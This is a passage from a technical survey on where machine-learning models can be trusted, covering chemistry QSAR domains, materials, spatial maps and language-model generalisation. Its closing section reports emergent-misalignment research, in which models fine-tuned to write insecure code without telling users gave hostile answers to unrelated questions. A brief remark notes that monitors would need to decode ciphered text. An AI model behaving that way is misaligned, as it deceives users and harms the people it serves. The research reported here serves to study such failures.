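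These experiments also leave out one cause of failure, a change in the correct answer for an image that stays the same. They only blur images, attack them or replace them with others. In the employment example of Cai and colleagues, a score computed only from recorded traits would be the same for two people with identical records, one in West Virginia and one in Maryland, even if their chances of having a job differed.

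## Chemistry, materials and maps: limits drawn around the training data

Chemists have for decades defined limits on where their models apply. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from its structure. Some regulations let companies submit these predictions, so regulators need to know which chemicals a model works for. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) therefore call for "a defined domain of applicability".

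The OECD defines this domain as the range of chemical structures and responses in which the model makes predictions with a given reliability. This is close to a competence region, but most methods for drawing the domain use only the training inputs, so they estimate something closer to the support.

### What regulators ask for

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) tells regulators how to check a model and its predictions. The developer has to describe the model's domain clearly enough for an assessor to decide whether a substance is in it, but the framework doesn't prescribe a method for drawing the domain. If a substance is clearly outside, the assessor should normally disregard the prediction unless there is a good reason to keep it, such as when an experiment is technically impossible. Substances near the edge need closer examination.

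Even when a substance is inside the domain, the assessor also checks how well the model predicts similar substances, preferably ones that were not in its training set, and whether the prediction fits what chemists know about the mechanism. If a model predicts that a substance does not cause skin allergies, but the substance is known to bind to proteins, the company has to explain the discrepancy. The OECD notes that a thorough check of this kind may offer more insight than the domain. Good results on newly tested similar substances can make a prediction more credible even when the substance is formally outside the domain.

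The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) says the framework records its ten years of experience with QSAR results under REACH, the EU's chemicals law. Published models often do not meet it. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (2025) examined models that predict whether chemicals disrupt thyroid hormones and found that about 37% had no explicit domain.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

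A descriptor is a number that describes a chemical, such as its weight or solubility. The simplest domain is a box that accepts a new chemical x if every descriptor j lies within the range of the training data:

minᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxᵢ xᵢⱼ

The box can have large empty corners. If the training set contains heavy molecules and highly soluble molecules but none that are both, a heavy, highly soluble molecule still falls inside the box.

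Leverage comes from linear regression. If X is the table of training descriptors, with one row for each chemical, the leverage of x is

h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

*Explainable Multi-Isoform QSAR, PubChem Concordance, and Applicability-Domain-Guided Prioritization* (2026) uses the customary cut-off

h* = 3(p + 1)/n

where p is the number of descriptors and n the number of training chemicals. When the regression includes an intercept, the average leverage of the training chemicals is (p + 1)/n, so the cut-off is three times the average. With 5 descriptors and 120 chemicals, it is 0.15. In a linear model, the variance of the fitted value at x is h(x) times the variance of the noise, which is why the standard error of a fitted line grows away from the data. For other kinds of model, leverage is only a measure of distance from the centre of the training set.

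Nearest-neighbour methods often describe a molecule by its fingerprint, a list of the small structural fragments it contains. The Tanimoto similarity of molecules A and B is the number of fragments they share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

T(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If A has 40 fragments, B has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. The distance is 1 − T. A common rule accepts a molecule if the distance to its nearest training molecule is at most

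D = d̄ + Zσ

where d̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the training molecules' own nearest-neighbour distances. The choice of Z is arbitrary. *Estimation of acute oral toxicity in rat using local lazy learning* (2014) sets it to 0.5, whereas *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* (2026) sets it to 3. If the distances followed a bell curve, the first rule would exclude about 31% of the training molecules and the second about 0.1%.

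The fourth method uses a kernel density estimate p̂ and converts it to a dissimilarity between 0 and 1:

d(x) = 1 − p̂(x) / maxᵢ p̂(xᵢ)

If the training data form a ring, the box and the leverage rule include the empty middle, while nearest-neighbour distance and density can exclude it. Density also distinguishes a chemical near one isolated training example from a chemical near many.

The software library *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) offers 11 such estimators. The cut-off can matter as much as the method. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) examined 18,992 computer-generated molecules that a model had rated as almost certain to have an odour. The share inside the domain was 93% with a minimum similarity of 0.25, 69% with 0.35 and 56% with 0.40.

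### Similarity and accuracy in molecules

In 2004, Robert Sheridan and colleagues at the drug company Merck tested whether similarity to the training molecules predicts accuracy. They hid some molecules in each of 20 company data sets, predicted their activity and compared the predictions with the measured values. The errors were smallest for molecules that had a very similar training molecule or many fairly similar ones. This trend appeared with every modelling method and set of descriptors they tried, but was weaker when the training molecules were diverse.

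Sheridan later compared similarity with other ways to estimate the error of random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. For diverse training sets, the spread of the trees' predictions and the predicted value itself contained almost all the useful information about error. Similarity to the nearest training molecule mattered more when all the molecules came from one chemical series.

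Recent studies mostly find the same trend. The thrombin study tested predictions of how strongly compounds inhibit an enzyme involved in blood clotting. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always giving the average. R² was 0.60 for the 962 test compounds inside the domain and about 0 for the 76 outside. *ToxLens* (2026) tested models for a range of toxic effects, and the average AUROC rose from 0.77 for the least similar quarter of test molecules to 0.86 for the most similar. The trend was strong for activity at the oestrogen receptor but inconsistent for some other effects.

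*A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction* (2026) included 209 PFAS, which are long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, and found almost no trend.

| Test compounds | Measure | Least similar quarter | Second | Third | Most similar quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin inhibitors | R² | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Oestrogen receptor activity | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
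| PFAS | AUROC | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

In the thrombin study, at least 180 of the about 260 compounds in the least similar quarter were inside the domain, so the boundary included many compounds from the range where the model was weak. The flat PFAS result may be due to the test design, which kept whole clusters of related compounds out of training, so that even the most similar test compounds were some distance from the training compounds. That result also covers only a small part of the problem, because just 12% of 20,793 other known PFAS had an average similarity of at least 0.5 to their five nearest training compounds.

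*Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage, 2024) compared methods on five public data sets about house prices, building energy, shellfish and wine. For each method, it ranked the test points from most to least trustworthy and accepted them in that order until the average error exceeded a fixed limit. Ranking by the spread of predictions in an ensemble, a group of models trained on different samples of the data, covered 62% of points on average. Leverage covered 48%, and distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour covered 46%. Coverage varied widely between data sets, with leverage covering 68% of the Californian housing data but only 27% of the wine data.

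### Testing a density boundary on materials

To test a boundary, a researcher must first decide which materials are actually inside it. *Determining Domain of Machine Learning Models using Kernel Density Estimates* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses four definitions of being inside.

| Basis | When a material counts as inside |
|---|---|
| Chemistry | Experts consider its chemical family similar to the training materials |
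| Single errors | The prediction error is below the mean absolute deviation of the training values |
| Group errors | The root-mean-square error of its group is below the standard deviation of the training values |
| Error bars | The model's error bars fit its group's actual errors better than those of a model that always predicts the average with the same error bar |

The two definitions based on prediction error are generous. They count a prediction, or group of predictions, as within the competence region if its error is smaller than the typical error of always guessing the average. An error just under that limit may still be far too large for an engineer choosing a steel.

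Schultz and colleagues used data on the movement of impurity atoms through metals (408 examples), the embrittlement of reactor steel (2,049), the strength of steels (312) and the temperatures at which materials become superconducting (6,253), plus an artificial data set with a known formula. On each data set they trained four types of model, namely random forests and ensembles of linear regressions, of support vector machines and of neural networks, which gave 20 combinations of data and model. Some tests held out random examples, and others held out whole clusters so that the test materials would be unlike anything in the training set. They then calculated the dissimilarity d for every test material and, for the last two definitions, grouped materials with similar values of d.

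Error generally rose with d. For group errors, a single cut-off in d perfectly separated the groups inside from those outside in 16 of the 20 combinations. With random forests on steel strength, for example, the groups that beat the average were exactly those below d = 0.85.

Individual materials were harder to classify. The best F1 score was above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations, but accepting every material can also score that high. When random forests predicted superconducting temperatures, 62% of test materials were inside the region of competence, so accepting all of them would give an F1 of 0.77. The best cut-off did no better. In seven combinations, the best cut-off accepted nearly every material. The method worked much better for impurities in metals. With random forests, the cut-off raised the share of good predictions from 57% to 96% and kept 89% of the good ones.

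For error bars, separation was perfect in nine combinations and slightly worse than the baseline in two. For chemistry, the density boundary perfectly separated reactor steels from unrelated alloys. But for impurities in metals, ensuring that 95% of accepted materials came from trusted chemical families meant rejecting 80% of the materials in those families.

The density estimate needs no labels, but Schultz and colleagues needed measured errors to choose a cut-off related to accuracy. They used at most 25 descriptors and warn that the method may fail with many more, as the slow convergence rates of density estimation would suggest. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) applied the same method to predictions of the energy needed to remove an electron from a material, and again both the predictions and their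 error bars got worse as d increased.

### Searching for subgroups with low error

In 2020, Christopher Sutton, Mario Boley and colleagues started from measured errors instead of density. Their method, subgroup discovery, searches for a short rule that describes materials on which a model does well. A rule might require one bond length to be above a certain value and another below a certain value. The search maximises

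coverage of the rule × (average error overall − average error under the rule)

Suppose the average error is 10. A rule that covers half the materials with an average error of 6 scores 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2. One that covers a tenth of them with an average error of 1 scores 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9, so the search ranks the broader rule higher.

Sutton and colleagues applied this to three models that predict the energy of transparent conducting oxides, which are used in electronics. The models had almost the same average error, which was too high to be satisfactory. But each did notably better in a different subgroup, a difference that no density boundary could show.

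Unlike a density threshold, subgroup discovery can also exclude a densely sampled region where the model is wrong. But it needs enough labelled errors to search, and because it tries many rules, some will look good by luck. A researcher therefore has to measure the chosen rule's error on fresh data. In a revised version of *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz and colleagues object that Sutton's method finds only one connected region, although a model may be accurate in several separate ones. Panapitiya and Saldanha (2023), in *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models*, also choose descriptor thresholds that reduce the measured error. To check the improvement, they compare it with the effect of removing random groups of molecules.

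### The area of applicability of a map

Environmental scientists often measure something at a few hundred places and use climate or satellite data to predict it everywhere else. The resulting maps can include regions with no measurements. One global map of soil worms covers central Africa, though none of its training data came from there.

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space*, propose showing predictions only within an "area of applicability". They first rescale each input variable j, such as rainfall, using its training mean m_j and standard deviation s_j, and multiply it by its importance w_j in the model:

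x′_j = w_j · (x_j − m_j) / s_j

A difference in a variable that the model barely uses then adds little to the distance. For a new location k, they find the nearest training point in these rescaled variables and divide by d̄, the average distance between pairs of training points:

DI_k = minᵢ ‖x′_k − x′ᵢ‖ / d̄

The dissimilarity index is 0 if a location has the same conditions as a training point, and above 1 if it is farther from the nearest training point than training points are from each other on average.

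The threshold comes from cross-validation, in which a researcher divides the data into parts called folds and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others. Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index of every training point using only points in other folds. They discard as outliers any values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile, and use the largest remaining value as the threshold. Cross-validation measured the model's error at distances up to about this threshold, so there is no basis for expecting the same error farther away.

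They tested the method in 972 simulations across Europe, using random forests, 19 climate variables and 25 to 100 training locations. On average, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error, and the error outside was much larger. In one example, where the quantity to predict ranged from 0 to 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside.

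In this example, the spread of the trees' predictions did not match the pattern of errors, although ensemble spread did best in Khurshid and colleagues' comparison. They drew their test points from a random split of the same data. But far from the training data, the trees in a random forest can all give similar constant predictions, so the spread may be small even where the predictions are wrong.

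Within the area, the index was less informative. Meyer and Pebesma used it to estimate the size of the error at each location, and their estimates had an average R² of only 0.21 with the true errors. The area also depends on how the training data are divided into folds. With 500 training points clustered around 50 places, random folds gave a small area with an estimated error of 0.019 and a true error of 0.022. Holding out whole clusters gave a much larger area, with an estimated error of 0.036 and a true error of 0.046.

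In 2021, Alexandre Wadoux and colleagues argued that holding out spatial blocks or clusters as folds has no theoretical basis as a way to measure a map's accuracy, and that researchers should test maps at randomly chosen locations instead. Fabian Schumacher, working with Meyer and others, later pointed out that the index doesn't distinguish a location with one similar training point from a location with many, and proposed also counting the similar points.

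The simulations also leave out unrecorded factors, such as past land use, which the index cannot detect.

### When a new element is not new to the model

Scientists' idea of what is unfamiliar can also be a poor guide to where a model will fail. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests in which they removed a category of materials from the training data, such as every material that contains magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry, and then tested models on it. When they left out one element at a time, a neural network called ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and a simpler model made of decision trees did for 68%. A rule against predicting for any material with a new element would therefore have blocked mostly accurate predictions.

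To find out why, they compressed the network's internal features to two dimensions and estimated the density of the training data there. Regions that the training data covered well contained 76% of the magnesium materials and 92% of the materials with five or more elements, which other researchers had used to demonstrate extrapolation. These regions contained only 13% of the oxygen materials, and R² was above 0.9 for those and close to 0 for the rest.

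Adding training data from the regions already covered did not reliably reduce error on materials outside them. When Li, Rubungo and colleagues increased a training set of materials without hydrogen from about 10,000 to a million, the error on materials containing hydrogen grew fivefold. The region where a model is competent can therefore shrink in places as its training set grows.

The density boundary was imperfect. Average error fell as density rose, but some materials in dense regions had large errors and some in sparse regions had small ones. Predictions outside the boundary could also be useful. For oxygen materials, the network's estimates were too high but had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so the network could still rank the materials reasonably well.

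### Why distance works better here than for images

Variational AI's *Why is QSAR so far behind other forms of machine learning* points out that the error of molecular models grows with distance from the training set, while the error of image classifiers does not. The choice of inputs is one likely reason. The reactor-steel models in Schultz's study used nine descriptors, including copper content and radiation dose, which affect how brittle the steel becomes. A photograph has thousands of pixel values, and moving the object slightly can change many of them without changing the correct label.

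Physical and chemical properties also tend to change gradually. Sheridan and colleagues found that similarity predicted accuracy better in data sets where similar molecules had similar activities. The exceptions are activity cliffs, where a small change to a molecule greatly alters its effect, so a model can be badly wrong about a molecule that closely resembles a training example.

Chemists can often check a prediction by measuring or calculating the true value. This shows how large the error is, whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. With enough checks, they can plot error against distance from the training data and choose a cut-off for the accuracy they need.

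Part of the difference may also come from a weakness of molecular models. Variational AI argues that modern image networks can extrapolate far from their training data, and if molecular models learned to do the same, distance from that data would predict their errors less well. The results for new elements suggest how this could happen. Most of the models that Li, Rubungo and colleagues tested describe an element by properties such as electronegativity, which lets them relate an element missing from the training data to similar ones. A language model that took the elements' names as text input did worst in most of the tests with a missing element.

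## Language models: does success follow training coverage

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. People then use it to translate, write software or prove theorems. Chemists can represent a molecule with descriptors chosen for their relevance to its properties, but there is no agreed list of coordinates for a prompt. Anyone testing whether a language model succeeds near its training data therefore has to define "near" first.

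### Four meanings of "near"

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-4 the line "Iqxx, uf ime zaf qjmofxk bxmzzqp rday ftq nqsuzzuzs" and asked it to move each letter back 12 places in the alphabet. The correct answer is "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Whether this prompt is near the training text depends on how distance is measured.

| Measure | What it compares | The cipher prompt |
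|---|---|---|
| Shared strings | Runs of words that also occur in the training text | Far, because the scrambled line has probably never appeared online |
| Topic | Subject matter | Near, because many web pages discuss ciphers |
| Task type | The operation that the prompt asks for | In between, because shift ciphers are common but a shift of 12 is over 100 times rarer online than a shift of 13 |
| Embedding distance | Lists of numbers that a network assigns to texts | Depends on the network |

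A competence boundary based on matching strings in the training data is far too tight. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^61 possible runs of 13 tokens, and 10 trillion tokens of training text contain at most 10^13 of them. String matching can also make a familiar question look new. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that rephrased test questions in the training data can affect a model's score even though string matching does not find them.

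Topic is too loose a measure of training coverage to predict where a language model will succeed. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The two prompts share a topic and differ by only a few digits, so most embeddings would probably also place them close together.

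Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot calculate any of these distances for the models people use most. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) names this as the main obstacle to testing leading models directly. Researchers instead work with public datasets, a developer's own records, or small models they train themselves.

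### Rare answers and rare concepts

GPT-4 decoded simple ciphers correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but 13% of the time when it was an unlikely sequence of words. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. Both tasks follow the same rules whatever the words are, so the probability of the words should not affect accuracy. McCoy and colleagues attribute the gap to the training task, which rewards a model for favouring likely text.

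The probability of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences by shifting each letter 13 places, it was right for 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones.

This makes it hard to draw a boundary around the inputs a model can handle, because two scrambled messages can look equally strange even if one hides an ordinary sentence and the other a jumble. A monitor would have to decode them to tell them apart. Checking the probability of the output could make things worse. When the correct answer is a jumble, a filter that rejects unlikely outputs will block it and accept a fluent wrong answer, such as GPT-4's answer to the cipher with a shift of 12, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

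*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the GPT-4 tests on an early version of o1, a newer model that OpenAI had trained to work through problems step by step. o1 did much better than GPT-4, especially on rare versions of common tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words, which is a rare task, with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

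Some effects of task frequency appeared only on harder problems. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order, but it had shown no such difference on easier lists. Later models may be even less sensitive to task frequency, but a test on which they score almost perfectly could not show whether the effect is gone.

For models that connect images and text, researchers have counted the training examples directly. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts, such as goldfish and abbey, and counted how many examples in five public training sets had each concept in both the image and its caption. They then tested 34 models, of which 10 match images with text and 24 generate images. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

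performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of training examples)

For instance, if a = 20% and b = 10%, a model would score 50% on a concept with 1,000 examples, 60% with 10,000 and 70% with 100,000.

Common concepts are also more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, which could explain why models perform better on them. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took a collection of 200 million examples, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets, and trained a model on the rest. Frequency still predicted performance. This suggests that counting examples provides information beyond the distance to the nearest training example.

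The trend fits a density level set better than it fits the support of the training data, because having a few examples of a concept is much less useful than having many. But performance rises gradually with the count, so the curve does not show where to put the threshold. The published trend lines also average over concepts with similar counts, so they don't show how hard an individual concept is to recognise, and a rare concept can be easier than a common one.

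### Small models with known training data

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of secret training data by training models from scratch on an artificial task. They were studying chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The inputs are short strings of letters. One operation, f₁, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other, f₂, moves the first letter to the end of the string. For example, f₁ turns APPLE into NCCYR, and f₂ then turns NCCYR into CCYRN. The model has to write both results.

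When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data, the models wrote the whole chain correctly every time. When the training data contained every pair except f₂ followed by f₂, the models got that pair right only 0.01% of the time. They never succeeded when the test included an operation missing from training.

Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or removing letters to reach the familiar length. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps failed when that number changed. Inserting meaningless tokens into the prompt reduced accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

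They also give a bound on the expected loss under the test distribution:

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2B·Δ + B·√( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here R̂_train is the average loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and Δ is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Under this bound, the loss can grow with distance but does not have to. If every test problem is a combination missing from the training data, the distributions do not overlap and Δ = 1. The bound is then at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so it does not limit the loss at all.

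The training pairs suggest a more specific explanation for the failure on f₂ followed by f₂. The models were trained on f₁ then f₁, f₁ then f₂, and f₂ then f₁. Whenever f₂ came first, f₁ came second, so the rule "after f₂, apply f₁" fits every training example. A model that learned this rule would get the first step of the missing pair right and the second wrong. The models did this, with 100% accuracy on the intermediate step and 0.01% on the answer. As with the café receipts, the examples did not determine what should happen in the missing combination.

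Another test shows that competence can depend on what counts as an error. Models trained only on f₁ followed by f₂ always gave the right final answer for f₂ followed by f₁, but always got the intermediate step wrong. For example, both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, but applying f₂ first should give PPLEA as the intermediate step, not NCCYR. These models are competent outside their training data only if the intermediate steps don't matter.

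Very little data was enough to extend the models' abilities. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further), it quickly learned a previously unseen combination that made up only about 0.015% of the new data.

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. He also argues that the task is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or go back after a mistake. Finally, he objects that people also reason badly outside their own fields, and that Zhao and colleagues do not compare the models with people.

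Zhao and colleagues partly answer the first objection. They found similar patterns in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on the task. However, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that the ability to combine learned steps improved consistently with model size in its experiments. The second objection is stronger, since a model that can notice a mistake and try again may cope with changes that a model following a fixed procedure cannot. The comparison with people matters much less for deciding where to trust a model than for deciding whether to call the process reasoning.

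Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) got nearly the opposite result on a similar task in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned an existing 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to apply five operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates, to strings of six symbols. The table shows its accuracy on problems of different lengths.

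| Fine-tuning examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step, written out | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 steps, written out | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| 3 and 5 steps, written out | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| 3 and 5 steps, answers only | 51% | 27% | 12% | 6% |

The model could also use familiar operations in new combinations. When Liang and colleagues left one operation out of all the multi-step examples and showed it only on its own, accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 67% and 87%, depending on which operation they left out.

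Their explanation is that the model learns to carry out one step and then repeats it. A final answer can be wrong only if some step was the first to go wrong, so

P(wrong answer) ≤ Σᵢ P(step i is wrong when everything before it is right)

If each of nine steps has a 1% chance of error, the answer is wrong at most 9% of the time, even if the model has never trained on a nine-step problem. The argument requires each step to resemble the training steps and the written state to contain everything the next step needs. When Liang and colleagues removed the list of remaining operations and the current input from the written steps, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

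A nine-step problem is therefore outside a boundary around whole problems but inside one around single steps. In both studies, the test problems did not overlap with the task's training problems, so the total variation distance between them was 1 and could not have predicted which models would succeed.

Qwen3-4B had an advantage over Zhao's small models because it was pretrained on a huge amount of text. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, since the larger Qwen model that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned showed the same weaknesses as their small ones. The variety of the examples probably matters too, because a shortcut such as "after f₂, apply f₁" no longer fits the data when five operations appear in many orders.

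Repeating a familiar step also helps only if the model uses the steps it writes. In *emergent reasoning*, Zhong (2026) describes small models that learned two-step arithmetic from worked examples. A model could calculate the answer from its intermediate step or directly from the question, and both methods fit error-free examples perfectly. To find out which method the models used, Zhong and his students changed the numbers in the intermediate step and checked whether the answer changed. It usually did when the training examples were error-free. When the written steps contained too many errors compared with the questions, the models learned to ignore the steps. Two training sets can therefore cover the same problems and still produce models that fail on different ones.

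### Procedures, stored answers and new proofs

Ruis and colleagues investigated which training documents a language model relies on. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output would change if one document were missing from its training data. The influence of a document x on a quantity f, here a measure of how likely the model is to produce a given answer, is

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

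where θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the training loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The gradient ∇L(x, θ) describes how the document pushes the parameters, and the rest of the formula converts that push into a change in f.

"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions each. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it occurred elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence the answers to others too, and many of them showed how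 to calculate a slope with a formula or code.

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) also found that training on the output of simple algorithms can later improve particular kinds of algorithmic reasoning. Training data can therefore help with tasks that differ from it in wording and topic, which makes it harder to trace a model's abilities to training text that resembles a given prompt.

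Ruis and colleagues used only familiar types of question (two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations), and the models could already answer at least 80% of similar questions. The models' competence extended beyond the strings in their training data, but the results don't show that it extended to new types of task.

Research mathematics is a harder test. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. No disproof was previously known, so models can evidently produce correct answers that their training text does not contain.

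The disproof is much less informative about which inputs a model can handle. Erdős's question is famous, and the training data probably included it many times, along with partial results and useful methods from related fields. If one measures distance from the training data by the prompt, the model succeeded on an input well inside that data, and only its output was new.

It is also a success on a single input. Without an assumption about how error varies between problems, it puts no bound on the model's error on any other conjecture, and readers can't tell from a published success how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve. The mathematicians also didn't need to know whether the question was within the model's competence region, because they could check the proof. Knowing the region's boundary is more useful when an answer takes a lot of work to check or can't be checked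 until someone has acted on it.

### Errors on easy questions

If models never failed on material their training data covered well, a boundary around that data would mark the minimum region where they are reliable. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for such a region using how difficult questions are for people instead of training coverage. They compared older and newer models from the GPT, Llama and BLOOM families. According to IBM's *Large(r) language models*, the questions covered addition, vocabulary, geography, and basic and advanced science.

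The models did better on questions that people find easy, but even on the easiest questions they made errors, and people did not catch those errors reliably. Newer models improved on hard questions without becoming dependable on easy ones. Older models often avoided answering, while newer ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. In selective prediction terms, coverage (the share of questions answered) rose partly because the models answered questions they should have refused.

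Simple sums and common words occur all over the web, so any boundary around the training data that is loose enough to be useful would probably include the easy questions that the models got wrong. In general, though, a question that is easy for people may still be far from the training data.

Zhou and colleagues later collected similar mistakes by models from late 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problem persisted, but not how common it was. Results from tests of newer models on other questions are mixed, partly because many apparent errors are mistakes in the tests.

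*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) corrected the answers and removed ambiguities in questions from 15 popular tests. Even with these corrections, the best models of the time got some elementary-school word problems wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined six physics tests and traced 63% of the supposed model errors they audited to faults in the tests themselves, such as incorrect reference solutions. The latest models were much better at physics than their published scores implied, so an estimate of where they fail based on those scores would have been largely wrong.

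Language models still had some very large weak spots in mid-2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) asked models and three people to solve 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions or tangled loops in a picture. The people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Counting is a common topic, but artificial puzzles like these may be rare in training data. The result is therefore better evidence that human difficulty is a poor guide to model difficulty than that models fail on familiar inputs.

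Text problems with explicit rules are closer to what language models learn from. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could apply rules with chains of exceptions, such as eligibility rules for applicants. Every leading model tested on one group of 43 cases got all of them right. In a set of 20 deliberately difficult cases, Claude Opus 4.7 failed two, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed one each. Several earlier results did not reproduce six weeks later with the same prompts and test software, so even an accurate description of where a model fails may soon be out of date.

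*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found no systematic relationship between the difficulty of a task and how well an agent handled small changes to it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead predict success from labelled tests.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Many companies fine-tune an existing model on a small dataset of their own. They know exactly what that dataset contains, even if the original training data are secret. This may not be enough to estimate where the model is competent, because fine-tuning can also change its behavior on subjects the dataset doesn't cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not tell the user. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile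 answers to some questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

A control experiment kept the flawed code but changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misalignment did not appear. Both datasets covered the same narrow subject with the same code, so a boundary around either one would look much the same, but only the original dataset made the model worse at answering unrelated questions.

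Later researchers found the same effect with other data and models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% in one test and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

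Narrow training can have distant effects because a model uses the same parameters for many different inputs. One small training step on an example x′ changes the parameters by −η∇ℓ(x′), where ℓ is the loss and η is the size of the step. The model's output at another input x then changes by approximately

−η ∇f(x) · ∇ℓ(x′)

This change is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles, and it need not be small when x and x′ look very different. In the simplest case, f(x) = wx, a training step that raises the prediction at x = 1 by 0.1 raises it at x = 10 by 1, so the effect is largest far from the training example.

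Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs of this kind of sharing inside fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning shifted the models' internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions. Misalignment appeared much more on some questions than on others, and the activity a question produced before fine-tuning helped predict how aligned the answer would be afterwards. Measurements inside the model may therefore give some warning of where misalignment will appear, even though the topic of the fine-tuning data does not.

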